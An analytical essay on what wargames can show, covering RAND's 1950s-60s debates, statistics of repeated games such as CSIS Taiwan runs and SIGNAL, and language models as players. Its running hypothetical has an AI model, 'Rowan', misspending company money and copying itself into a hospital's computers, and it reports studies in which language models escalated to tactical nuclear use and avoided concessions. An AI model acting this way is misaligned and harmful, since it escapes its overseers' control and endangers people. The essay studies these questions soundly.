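Rubel makes one exception to his own rule, for games about command and control. In these games, the players sit in groups that represent headquarters, with communications equipment and rules about who may give which orders. The ships are imaginary, but the players actually write orders, misread them and wait for them to arrive. So if orders take 40 minutes under one arrangement and 15 under another, the difference in the staffs' speed is real.

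Researchers can therefore treat what they learn about command in such a game as experimental data. A single run gives them little confidence, and most games run only once. Rubel cites the Naval War College's Scud Hunt experiment to show that repeated play of a simple game can produce valid statistics. To apply the results elsewhere, researchers must still assume, as experimenters usually do, that other staffs under other pressures will behave similarly. In the Rowan game, the time that real duty officers take to pass on the laboratory's report, using their own telephone lists, would be experimental data, but researchers would still be guessing whether a real laboratory would have reported anything.

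The exception covers only the part of the game that is real, and people can easily apply it too broadly. In 2000, the Naval War College's annual Global War Game put players on the brink of a war in which they had to act very quickly to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide fast. The military players quickly got approval to strike first and won overwhelmingly. The official report praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought its version of national leadership was too unrealistic to support that judgment. The officers may really have worked faster with the network, but their victory also depended on the almost immediate approval of a first strike, which the directors had arranged.

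## Whether play can show more than the players already believed

In the 2000 Global War Game, the quick approval of a first strike came from the directors, not from anything the players worked out. A skeptic might suspect that every game is like this and only repeats, in a more exciting form, what its designers and players already believed. A sponsor could then learn just as much by interviewing the same people, for much less money.

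In 1964, three colleagues at RAND argued about whether games can show more than the players already believed. Robert Levine criticized games. The economist Thomas Schelling defended them, as did William Jones, who had helped to run them since the mid-1950s. They circulated their drafts through RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine later published the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he thought the issues were still relevant. He knew the method first-hand, since a RAND memorandum on crisis gaming thanks him for taking part in one or more of the games.

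### Levine's objections and the replies

Levine worried that playing one scenario in detail would make it seem more real than the scenarios nobody had played, leading participants to regard something plausible as probable. He also complained that games used "ersatz history", because the scenario departs a long way from present events, and "ersatz people", because the players differ from the officials they portray. He thought these substitutions biased games so much that they were a poor source even of hypotheses, which is a harsher verdict than any of the military handbooks give. Finally, he thought there was a substantial chance that people would read a game result as a confirmed policy conclusion if a report worded it like one.

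Jones replied to the complaint about history that a designer could get a usable scenario for three or four years ahead by starting from today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment. He claimed only that this was better than some alternatives, such as fighting the last war again. Writing in 1964, he expected the Arab-Israeli conflict to last until 1970 and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to persist. He was right about both, but he had made these forecasts by following the news, before anyone played a game.

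Newspapers don't solve the problem of ersatz people, the players who stand in for real decision-makers. Jones (1985) later addressed it in *On Free-Form Gaming* by insisting on knowledgeable participants, arguing that without them a game is at best a training game and at worst useless. Such participants help, but a retired diplomat who knows how a foreign ministry works may still not decide as the foreign minister would.

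Schelling argued that games can produce real misunderstandings, which a single analyst can't do. He defined a game as having at least two separate decision centers, neither of which fully knows what the other is planning or has seen. People separated in this way can misunderstand, bluff and intimidate each other. A team that works together can't produce a real misunderstanding either, because everyone on it knows what its messages mean.

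He compared this to a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he already knows where it is. He has to show the picture to someone else to find out. Suppose the laboratory in the Rowan game wants to warn the government discreetly and announces "unscheduled maintenance" on its newest model. The laboratory's team can't tell whether this hint is obvious until it sees whether a government team in another room notices it.

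Schelling's reply shows that a game can produce something the players did not already have. It does not fully answer Levine, because the people in the other room may be better or worse than real officials at noticing hints.

### The list nobody can write

Schelling returned to the subject in a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", where he conceded that most of the attractions of games don't make them different in principle from ordinary analysis. Games motivate people, help them remember maps, and let them try out policies they aren't ready to propose seriously, but an analyst working alone could reach the same results. He made one exception, based on what he called an impossibility theorem, that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him.

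The theorem that a planner can't list the things that would never occur to him is true by definition, since anything he lists has occurred to him. The argument for games also depends on the claim that an opponent will think of some of the missing items and act on them, forcing the planner to respond. Whether that happens depends on who the opponent is. She will overlook things too, and if she and the planner went to the same staff college, they may overlook many of the same things. The risk of shared omissions is even greater if copies of one language model play every role.

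The theorem also seems to show only that the planner needs another person's help, and he could get that by asking a critic to attack his plan. For many problems this would be enough. A clerk who knew how many ships were available could have warned the Admiralty about the shortage that Grierson's game took months to reveal. A brainstorming group could also lengthen the planner's list, probably in an afternoon.

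A critic who has read the plan knows what each step is for, and so can't easily misread a step as an adversary would. Members of a brainstorming group can mention an idea and move on, whereas an opponent in a game acts on it and leaves the planner to deal with the result. These advantages of a game come mostly from keeping people apart and making them respond to each other. A planner could get some of the same benefit by showing a draft message to someone who knows nothing about the plan and asking what it seems to mean. A game does this over several moves, so it can also show what happens after both sides have acted on a misreading.

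### Where a surprise comes from

A surprise in a game can come from something one player already knew, a consequence nobody had worked out, choices people made separately, or something the designer put in. A single surprise often combines several of these.

Suppose three players in the Rowan game each know a different fact. The laboratory's finance director knows that her office freezes a company card as soon as anyone reports a fraud. The laboratory's head of security knows that the only record of what Rowan did is on the rented computers. An engineer on the government team, who used to work for a rental company, knows that such companies erase a customer's computers when a payment fails. The players need all three facts to see that reporting a fraud could erase the record.

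In the first move, the finance director hears that Rowan has been spending company money and freezes the card. The umpire asks the engineer what will happen to the computers, and she says the rental company will erase them that night. In the second move, the head of security asks for the records and learns they are gone. The laboratory's routine response to the fraud has destroyed the evidence of what its model did.

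The three of them could have worked this out without playing, since it follows from facts they already knew, but they wouldn't have known which facts to mention. If each of them knows 200 things that might matter in the crisis, there are 200³, or 8 million, ways to combine one fact from each person. Play narrows these down quickly because the finance director has to do something about the card, and somebody then has to say what happens next. A good chairman who took the group through the first day hour by hour might also have found the problem, so the example supports working through events in order more than it supports wargames in particular.

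The engineer already knew the fact she told the other players, but the conclusion was new to all of them, including her. Jones describes both effects in an imaginary game about two South American countries: all the players learn something that one or two of them knew from their work, and political, economic and military factors combine in a way that no single specialist had foreseen. He concludes only that the sponsor should take a broader look at the real situation, which is appropriately cautious because the players may have been wrong about one of the facts.

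Surprises that arise from the teams' separate choices are harder to check. Suppose the laboratory waits a day before reporting so that it can find out what happened. The government, which has heard a rumor, takes the silence for a cover-up and sends in the police. Neither team planned a raid on a laboratory that was about to report itself. This is a case of what Hanley calls strategic indeterminacy, made worse because each side misjudges what the other is thinking. A game theorist could easily list the four combinations of waiting or reporting and waiting or raiding, but could not tell from that list how suspicious a day of silence looks to people who have heard a rumor.

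Levine's complaint about ersatz people matters much more here than in the example of the frozen card. In that example, it doesn't matter who discovers that rental companies erase computers when the rent is unpaid, because anyone can call one and ask. But if the players on the government team are more suspicious than real officials, the sponsor may learn little from the raid except what those players are like, though it still supports the claim that a raid could happen.

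Designers and umpires can also surprise the players by making something up. If the umpire announces that Rowan has copied itself into a hospital's computers, all eight players may be astonished, but they have learned nothing about whether an AI model could do this. They may still learn something from how they respond. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran political-military games at MIT, pointed out in 1984 that the designer makes the controlling prediction in such a game before play starts, when choosing the situation the players will face.

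The designer's beliefs can also enter through the rules, where players are less likely to notice them. In 2022, RAND researchers who had worked on games about Russia met to discuss how those games compared with the war in Ukraine. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) contrasts how Russian forces performed in the games with their relatively poor performance in the war. If a game's rules assume that an army can supply its troops and coordinate its units, even imaginative players won't discover through play that it can't.

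Umpires may even base events in the game on what the players already expect. Jones advises the control group, which acts as umpire, to listen to the teams' debates and note what they think might happen. Players are more likely to accept a development as plausible if it resembles one they have already considered. This is sensible advice for keeping players engaged, but it makes the game less likely to surprise them. It also means that a team should not treat events that match its expectations as independent confirmation.

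Analysts can sort out much of this in the debrief by tracing each surprise to its source. They need to ask who knew the relevant facts before play began, who made each choice, and which events came from the control group. If they report only that "the players were surprised to lose the records," readers can't judge whether the surprise was informative.

### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a game about the Cold War. Players in the mathematicians' game were quick to use nuclear weapons, while those in the social scientists' game never used them. One possible explanation is that a game's outcome simply follows its players' beliefs.

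*Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the two games, describes how they differed. In the mathematicians' game of 1954, a few players jointly managed nineteen countries, traded five commodities and could see each other's boards. A table fixed the damage from a hydrogen bomb, with one entry removing 50 percent of the target country's capital and 30 percent of its population. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and the player running an artificial Middle East then occupied them both. The final round covered about two years of game time and also ended in atomic war.

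Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, hoped games of this kind could predict the consequences of an American strategy. He thought political experts should help set up the model but should not use their intuition while it was running, and he compared the human player to an analogue computer. Such a game could still reveal consequences nobody had calculated, but it was designed to leave as little room as possible for the players' own ideas.

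The social scientists objected that international politics depended on culture, psychology and judgment. They played their own game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each region played its governments, and three senior State Department officers joined them for the last round, which took up nearly all the players' time for a month. Players could try anything the referees did not consider unreasonable. They submitted their moves in secret, but the referees could leak them or leak false information. A separate group, the Committee on Nature, introduced famines, deaths of important people and other events outside any government's control.

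The players' beliefs may explain part of the difference between the two games, but the rules, secrecy, level of detail and pace also differed. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the social scientists' restraint mainly to the realism of their game, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. To test these explanations, RAND would have needed to have each group play the other's game. If the mathematicians had kept using hydrogen bombs, that would suggest the players made the difference, while if the social scientists had started using them, it would suggest the game did.

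W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, noticed that players who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print or in the classroom usually became cautious once they had to make the decisions themselves in the game. This counts against the idea that the players simply acted out their opinions.

The players may already have been more cautious than their articles suggested. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that players bring professional beliefs, attitudes to risk and ways of interpreting events that might never come up in an interview. If these players were already cautious, the game revealed something they believed but had not said, which would still be new to a researcher and perhaps to the players. But they may instead have acted cautiously because their colleagues were watching, or because the referees made every bold move look dangerous.

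Later games provide more direct evidence that the choice of players matters. MIT adopted the social scientists' design, and the political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports his finding that players used nuclear weapons in only two of them, and that diplomats, officers and professional strategists were more reluctant to use them than other players. Beliefs may explain this reluctance, but these professionals also differed from other players in age, experience and how much they cared about their reputations.

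The social scientists' game also shows how hard it is to separate a discovery from an opinion acted out. All the teams except the American one had instructions to behave as they thought their governments would. The French team kept changing its commitments, which infuriated the Americans, but this mostly showed what RAND's experts thought of France. The Soviet team followed a "peaceful" policy while it modernized its forces, and the NATO countries became unwilling to spend heavily on defense until they knew that the weapons would make sense. The Soviet policy was also an expert's guess. The NATO countries' reluctance to spend is a better candidate for a discovery, because it depended on how several teams responded.

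### How to measure a new insight

Players usually say they have learned something. In a 2019 survey at the US Naval War College, more than 95 percent of students who had played a wargame agreed that it had value, but the survey included no objective measure of learning. Students can enjoy a game and find it useful without being able to name anything they learned from it.

A change of mind is better evidence than satisfaction that players learned something, but it is not necessarily an insight. Davison reported that participants judged real foreign policy decisions differently after playing. Levine thought play made one scenario feel more real than the others, so he would have expected this change even from a worthless game. Bloomfield compared leaving a game to waking from a vivid dream, and said the emotions took time to wear off. Among 77 participants in MIT games, about 65 percent described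 their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". Strong feelings may help people take a danger seriously, but they may also lead them to overestimate how likely it is.

Researchers could test for insight by recording participants' beliefs before and after a game. Each time, they would ask participants to list the ways the crisis could go wrong and to say how likely each one is. The beliefs need to be written down because moves alone don't reveal them. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* points out that players can reach the same decision from very different understandings of the situation.

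The researchers would also need a comparison group that discusses the same scenario for the same length of time but doesn't play. They should assign people to the two groups at random, since those who volunteer for games may be more open to new ideas. Suppose independent experts have found 20 weaknesses in the government's plans for an incident like Rowan. Before the exercise, people in both groups can name 6 of them on average. Afterwards, the players can name 11 and the discussion group can name 10. The players have learned of 5 more weaknesses, but play added only about 1, because the other group learned of 4 through discussion alone.

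A list prepared in advance would miss anything the experts hadn't thought of, which is what Schelling's argument is about. So judges who don't know which group each person was in should also check any items that people add. Asking the same questions again a few months later would show whether the insights last after the excitement fades. It would support Levine's worry if the players had also become much more confident that the scenario will happen, despite learning no fact that makes it more likely.

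In an experiment that partly addresses this question, Waddington, Venkatesh, Davidson and Alexander randomly assigned 141 college students either to play Defcon, a computer game about nuclear war, or to read an article. They measured the students' attitudes to nuclear weapons before and afterwards, and found statistically significant differences between the groups on three pairs of questions. Women and students who seldom played games changed their attitudes more than the others. The researchers also interviewed 20 other participants about how the game might prompt people to think critically about nuclear weapons.

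Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed only because one contained more people who like games. But the experiment measured attitudes, and a student can come to feel differently about nuclear weapons without thinking of any new possibility. The comparison group read instead of talking, so the results can't show whether play does better than discussion. Defcon's designers also decided what a nuclear war would look like, so the students may have been responding to the designers' beliefs.

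## What repeated human play shows about frequencies

The *Defcon* experiment used random assignment to test how a game affects its players. Researchers can use the same method to study what players do in a game. They build two versions that differ in one respect, assign players to them at random, and count how often a given event happens in each. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) proposed running wargames enough times for statistical analysis.

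*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) makes an unusually strong claim for repetition: a game played once shows at best one potential future, whereas repeated trials might show which future is most likely. Goldblum had earlier told Federal Computer Week (2019) that when a few officials play through a few scenarios, analysts may learn only how those people would react.

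In PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), Schneider says wargames are mainly valuable for explaining the choices that lead to an outcome. In her view, repeated play can show that a behavior is common among players, which is a weaker claim than saying an outcome is likely in the real world.

### What stays the same between runs

Outcome counts are hard to interpret unless the runs are all of the same game or their differences are known exactly. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three "gaming experiments" at RAND, each about a different crisis in Europe in the late 1960s. In the first game, two teams of five played for two afternoons and revealed their plans to each other between moves. The second took five mornings, and the teams were kept apart. In the third, the teams met on alternate mornings for two weeks, and the American side had separate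 political and military sections. Averch and Lavin changed the format each time to correct faults in the previous game, which improved the games but made it impossible to tell what had caused any difference between them.

The teams nevertheless behaved alike in all three games. The American side refused to negotiate until the Soviet side restored the previous situation. The Soviet side tended to match each American step, and the Americans then moved to much higher levels of violence. This similarity is more impressive because the games involved different crises. But all three games also had a serious flaw. The two sides could not talk privately, and the umpires screened all their messages. Averch and Lavin thought this contributed to the escalation, because a diplomatic note without a military move tended to look like weakness. Some people also played in all three games. Averch and Lavin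 concluded that the games "do not serve predictive purposes" and were useful for generating hypotheses.

In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a RAND game to be repeated. It had a system for recording play, and researchers could change the values of key variables and run it again. Niblack and Kanter offered only tentative hypotheses from the game, along with conclusions about the method.

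The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has since run a much longer series of games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 runs. Three used the same base scenario and 21 used different assumptions, and rules instead of expert referees decided the results of combat (Vermilion China, *CSIS Wargame Analysis*). Cancian and Heginbotham report that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Cancian and Heginbotham later ran 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, again with a wide variety of scenarios (*Lights Out?*).

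Two university projects kept more of the game constant. In one, the International Crisis War Game, each team acts as a national security cabinet and writes a plan for each of two crises. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, analyzed play by 580 people in 115 teams. The researchers varied only whether a team's nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability and whether the team had a cyber exploit, a means of attacking the other side's system.

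According to the agenda for an online session of this game (Hoover Institution, 2020), teams had 40 minutes to respond to the first crisis, then rejoined the other teams to hear about the second. So the second crisis apparently did not depend on what a team had decided in the first. This makes teams easier to compare, but it also makes the game more like a survey.

In SIGNAL, the online game about nuclear weapons, decisions do affect later events. Three players each run an imaginary country for five rounds, scoring points by building, gathering resources and keeping their territory. In each round they mark places where they might act and lay cards face down, then choose which cards to play. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons, and the rules determine the results without an umpire.

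In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as warheads with a low explosive yield. Some strategists think these weapons strengthen deterrence, while others fear that leaders would be more willing to use them. In 209 games the nuclear countries had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored ones.

### What a count estimates

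Heginbotham said that China attacked American bases in Japan in all but five runs of the CSIS invasion game (The Washington Times, 2023). That is 19 of 24 runs, or 79 percent. If these had been independent runs of a single game, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 58 to 93 percent. The interval would estimate how often China attacks those bases in games with that scenario, those rules and that pool of players.

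But the designers changed an assumption in most of the runs, so the 79 percent is an average over different versions of the game, weighted by how often they chose to play each one. Suppose China attacks the bases in 90 percent of runs of one version and 30 percent of runs of another. If the designers play the first version 20 times and the second 4 times, they should expect attacks in 80 percent of runs. If they play each version 12 times, they should expect 60 percent, even though nothing about China or the rules has changed.

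A count of zero in a small number of runs also doesn't show that an outcome is rare. Suppose no laboratory team deletes the model in 24 independent runs of the Rowan game. If teams delete it at a long-run rate *p*, the chance of seeing no deletions is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12 percent, so the 24 runs can't rule out any lower rate at the usual 95 percent level. Ruling out rates of 1 percent or more would take 299 runs without a deletion.

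If instead the organizers play only once and the team deletes Rowan, the usual two-sided 95 percent interval for the rate of deletion runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. It stops at 2.5 percent because at any lower rate, deletion would have less than a 2.5 percent chance of occurring in a single run. A single run is therefore compatible with almost any rate, although it may be enough to show that an outcome is possible.

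These calculations assume that the runs are independent. The 580 players in the International Crisis War Game decided in teams, so they did not make 580 independent decisions. Each of the 115 teams faced both crises, and a team that was cautious in one was probably cautious in the other, so the teams did not make 230 independent decisions either.

One of Reddie and Goldblum's tables shows how the same evidence can be counted twice. They analyzed nuclear use first by game and then by player, with 850 nuclear-armed players in the 425 games. Before they add the players' characteristics, the two analyses give identical estimates, but the standard errors (which measure sampling uncertainty) are smaller by a factor of √2 in the analysis by player. This would happen if they had entered each game's result twice, once for each nuclear-armed player. The effect of tailored weapons is not statistically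 significant in either analysis, so their conclusion doesn't change, but the analysis by player appears to add no new information about that effect.

Who the players are matters as much as how many there are. SIGNAL's players came from social media, mailing lists, campus events and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, a letter to *Science*, RAND researchers Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) criticized the plan for games of this kind. According to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, they argued that studying international conflict requires players who are experts in geopolitics. Reddie replied that they might be right, but that this was a testable theory and they had no data for it.

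SIGNAL offers a partial test. Games with more players who had worked in national security, or who reported knowing about nuclear issues, did not differ significantly in whether anyone used a nuclear weapon. High-yield weapons, however, were more common in games with more players from national security. This comparison cannot settle the dispute, because working in national security is very different from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

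### Why the level can mislead

Reddie and Goldblum's coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in 152 of the 209 SIGNAL games with only high-yield weapons, or 73 percent. CSIS and a wargaming laboratory at MIT later ran a game about an invasion of Taiwan in 2028. Both sides could use nuclear weapons, and players used them in 8 of 15 runs, or 53 percent, according to California Insider's *China, US Could Go to Nuclear War Over Chinese Invasion of Taiwan*.

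With only 15 runs in the second game, chance could explain the gap between 53 and 73 percent. The two games also had different players, crises and rules, so neither rate can represent nuclear crises in general. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice. One possible answer, which the games can't test, is that designers put their players in worse crises than most leaders have faced. If so, the high rates might be reasonable for those crises.

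Part of the SIGNAL rate comes from a rule that tells players in advance which round is the last, so they can use nuclear weapons in that round without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum leave out the final round, the rate in games with only high-yield weapons drops from 73 to 61 percent. The rule may still affect the 61 percent figure, because players can prepare for the last round in earlier ones.

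### When a difference is more reliable

Researchers who distrust the frequencies a game produces may still trust the difference between two versions of the game. Suppose real laboratories would conceal an incident like Rowan's 30 percent of the time, and a law requiring them to report it would lower that to 20 percent. Suppose also that players conceal it 20 percentage points more often than real executives, with or without the law, because their careers are not at risk. The game then gives rates of 50 and 40 percent. The difference is still the correct 10 points, because subtracting one rate from the other removes the error they share.

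This works only if the error adds the same amount to both rates. If boldness instead doubles the rate of concealment, the game gives 60 and 40 percent, and the law appears to prevent twice as much concealment as it would in reality. The game would still correctly show that the law helps, but we couldn't tell from the results whether the error had added to the rates or multiplied them. And if players conceal the incident in nearly every run of both versions, the results will show little of any effect the law has.

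The error may also affect how players respond to the change the researchers are testing. Players who cannot be prosecuted have less reason to obey a reporting law than real executives do. They might conceal the incident half the time with or without the law, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the law has no effect.

SIGNAL may have a problem of this kind. Its high-yield card permanently destroys six spaces on the map, and its low-yield card destroys one. If real leaders care less about the area destroyed than about breaking a taboo on nuclear weapons of any size, players will be more tempted to use the low-yield card than leaders would be to use the real weapon. That error would appear only in games that include the card, so it would not cancel out when they are compared with games that don't.

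Dropouts could also distort the comparison. Reddie and Goldblum analyzed only games that lasted at least three rounds and that all three players finished. If people are more likely to quit after a high-yield attack than after a low-yield one, the finished games with and without tailored weapons will differ in ways that random assignment does not correct.

The comparison found almost no difference. Players used nuclear weapons in 158 of 216 games (73.1 percent) when tailored weapons were available, and in 72.7 percent of games when they were not. The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. If the rate without tailored weapons is about 73 percent, the 95 percent interval for their effect allows a rate with them from 64 to 81 percent. Goldblum told Popular Science that "we really can't say much" without more data. When the last round is excluded, the rates are 66 percent with tailored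 weapons and 61 percent without them, a difference that is still not statistically significant.

So even 425 games could not detect an effect of a few points, and a small series is much less likely to detect one. Suppose the organizers of the Rowan game play each version 12 times, and the laboratory conceals the incident in 9 runs without the law and 5 with it. If the law had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise by chance about 21 percent of the time.

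Reddie and Goldblum also put similar choices to 208 people in a survey. Thirty-three percent recommended using nuclear weapons at some point when they had only high-yield ones, and 64 percent did when they also had tailored ones. This difference was 31 points in the survey but less than one point in the game. Goldblum and Reddie later reported "some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, and the statistically significant support came from the survey.

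The survey's design probably explains some of this difference. Respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. If only their top recommendation counts, the rates fall to about 9 and 15 percent and the difference is no longer significant. The larger difference is still informative, because real policy debates also include options that nobody ranks first, but it is better evidence of which options people would consider than of what they would do.

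Schneider and colleagues' findings also mainly concern differences. They report that vulnerabilities in a team's own command system gave it no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Exploits against the other side's system encouraged riskier behavior, including aggressive campaigns against that side's nuclear forces. Vulnerabilities also led teams to hand launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automation, which could cause an accidental launch.

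This result could be useful to a government even if the teams were far too willing, or too reluctant, to fight. Its usefulness depends more on whether they judged the exploit as real officials would. A team that reads about an exploit in a game briefing may trust it more than a president would trust an agency's promise that an untested cyberattack will work. If so, some of the overconfidence came from the game setting, and comparing teams with and without an exploit would not remove it, because only teams with an exploit could be overconfident in one.

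### More runs of the wrong game

A numerical example illustrates Sabin's objection to replaying one design. Suppose real laboratories conceal such incidents 30 percent of the time, while players of the Rowan game conceal them in 50 percent of runs over the long run. If players conceal the incident in 12 of 24 runs, the 95 percent interval is 29 to 71 percent, which just includes the real rate. If they conceal it in 200 of 400 runs, the interval narrows to 45 to 55 percent and excludes the real rate. The larger study estimates the game's rate more precisely, but anyone who uses its interval to forecast what real laboratories will do will have more confidence in a wrong estimate.

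Repeating a wargame does not remove a bias that every run shares. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares repeated runs with a single language model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The paper grants that averaging over different people removes some individual quirks. But every group of players still faces the same scenario and rules. The paper also points out that games give players a strong bias toward action, and such a bias would persist however many people played.

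They favor repeated games, which gives their criticism of current practice some credibility. Most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance or account for errors and biases, and did not include enough control games. They want researchers to vary the setup and calibrate players against data from outside the game, though they admit that no such data exist for nuclear war.

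Defenders of repeated play reply that published rules and varied assumptions let readers see what a result depends on. For example, the CSIS team's base scenario assumes that China's amphibious forces are as competent as American ones were in 1944 and 1945. A reader who finds this too generous can dispute that specific assumption, which is rarely possible when an umpire relies on private judgment. Cancian and colleagues also discuss why their results differ from those of the Defense Department's classified games, but outsiders can't examine those games. Reddie and Goldblum published SIGNAL's manual, data and analysis files, so anyone can check whether they counted games twice.

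This is a good answer to the charge that repeated games hide their assumptions, but it only partly addresses whether those assumptions are wrong, because designers can vary only what they have thought of and each new version uses up runs. The CSIS base scenario had three runs, so even an outcome that occurred in all of them could have a long-run rate as low as 29 percent in that version. If an outcome persists when the designers change an important assumption, that is better evidence that it doesn't depend on that assumption. Exploratory modeling aims to choose such changes systematically.

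Goldblum and Reddie want other teams to be able to repeat an experiment and check its result. This would catch mistakes in recruiting players or handling data, but a second team using SIGNAL would still have the card that destroys six spaces and players who know which round is last. A group that designed its own game about low-yield weapons would probably make different mistakes, so agreement between the two games would be stronger evidence than another 425 runs of SIGNAL.

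## Language models as players in many-run games

Because studies with human players seldom get beyond the few hundred games of SIGNAL, some researchers have replaced the people with language models.

By 1986, RAND's work on automated players, which Perla and Barrett had mentioned in 1985, had produced programs that played the American and Soviet national commands in a computerized wargame. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes the system they were part of, which accepted either human players or expert systems (programs that follow rules written by specialists). A language model can respond to anything someone can put into words, not only to situations such rules cover, so it can also play free-form games.

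Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, an open-source program for such games. To play the Rowan game, the program would send a language model a role prompt, such as "You lead a laboratory that wants to avoid a scandal." It would add the state of the game, a written record of everything that player knows so far, and ask what the player does. The model would write its move in ordinary sentences. A separate request, which would leave out the laboratory's move, would produce the government's. Then rules, a human umpire or another language model would determine what happens when both moves take effect. The program would add the result to the record and repeat the cycle until the last move. A new run would start with an empty record, and it would differ from the first because the model picks its words partly at random.

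In one demonstration, the leaders of two invented countries dispute a province in a game with a single move covering a year. Hogan and Brennen made each leader either a dove, told to avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, told to pursue national aims "even if it requires starting a war." Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen caution against trusting the raw probabilities, but they think such runs can show how personalities affect outcomes. The runs are better evidence that the model follows its role prompt than of how hawks behave, because the prompt had already told the hawks that war was acceptable. A harder test would describe each leader's career and leave war out of the prompt.

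Snow Globe can also run a tabletop exercise about AI accidents. One simulated player replaces the whole group and finishes in under a minute, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes. The exercise is faster partly because it has no separate teams, which Schelling thought a game needs.

### The case for cheap runs

Suppose again that a reporting law reduces the share of runs in which players conceal the Rowan incident from 50 to 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the organizers would need about 390 runs with the law and another 390 without it. With eight new players in every run, that is 6,240 people, and nobody could find that many laboratory executives and senior officials. League and Dawson expect language models to produce hundreds of runs in hours, whereas games with human players produce dozens over months.

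A language model starts each run with no memory of the previous one, unlike a person who plays the same scenario twice, though its training text may include a similar scenario. Researchers can change one sentence of the briefing and keep everything else the same, whereas human players have different backgrounds and their moods change from day to day. They can also ask the model to write down its reasons before each move.

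Supporters conclude that probabilistic wargaming, which is impractical with people, is now feasible. A team could play the Rowan game a thousand times under each of thirty sets of assumptions and report how the frequency of every outcome changes. Supporters are right that running this many games is now practical. But the resulting frequencies would still be conditional on the game's assumptions, and now also on the particular language model that played the roles.

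### Escalation in games between models

Two experiments in 2024, summarized in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), gave language models a reputation for escalating. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on the wording of the scenario. Payne objects that such studies mostly used single decisions or simple payoffs, which don't let players build a reputation or learn about each other.

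His own games are much longer. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, described in words without numbers, that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

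Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Three of the 42 sides reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into all-out war. The count of three therefore partly reflects a rule Payne wrote, rather than a tendency of the models.

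The largest change in behavior came with deadlines. In open-ended scenarios, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games and lost every game to both rivals. In scenarios with a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its games. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was played both with and without one.

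Later work examines why models escalate rather than whether they do. Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves. Panda and Reddie blame the training text, which in their view contains far more reasoning about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the design of the game. They had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let the players set their own goals. The crisis ended without war, even when they gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When they instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, and they admit that their games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

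The same essay slightly overstates the contrast. It reports that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations, but 95 percent is the share of his games in which both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals. His percentages for tactical use work out to 32 of 42 sides, so tactical use occurred in at least 16 of the 21 games and possibly in all of them.

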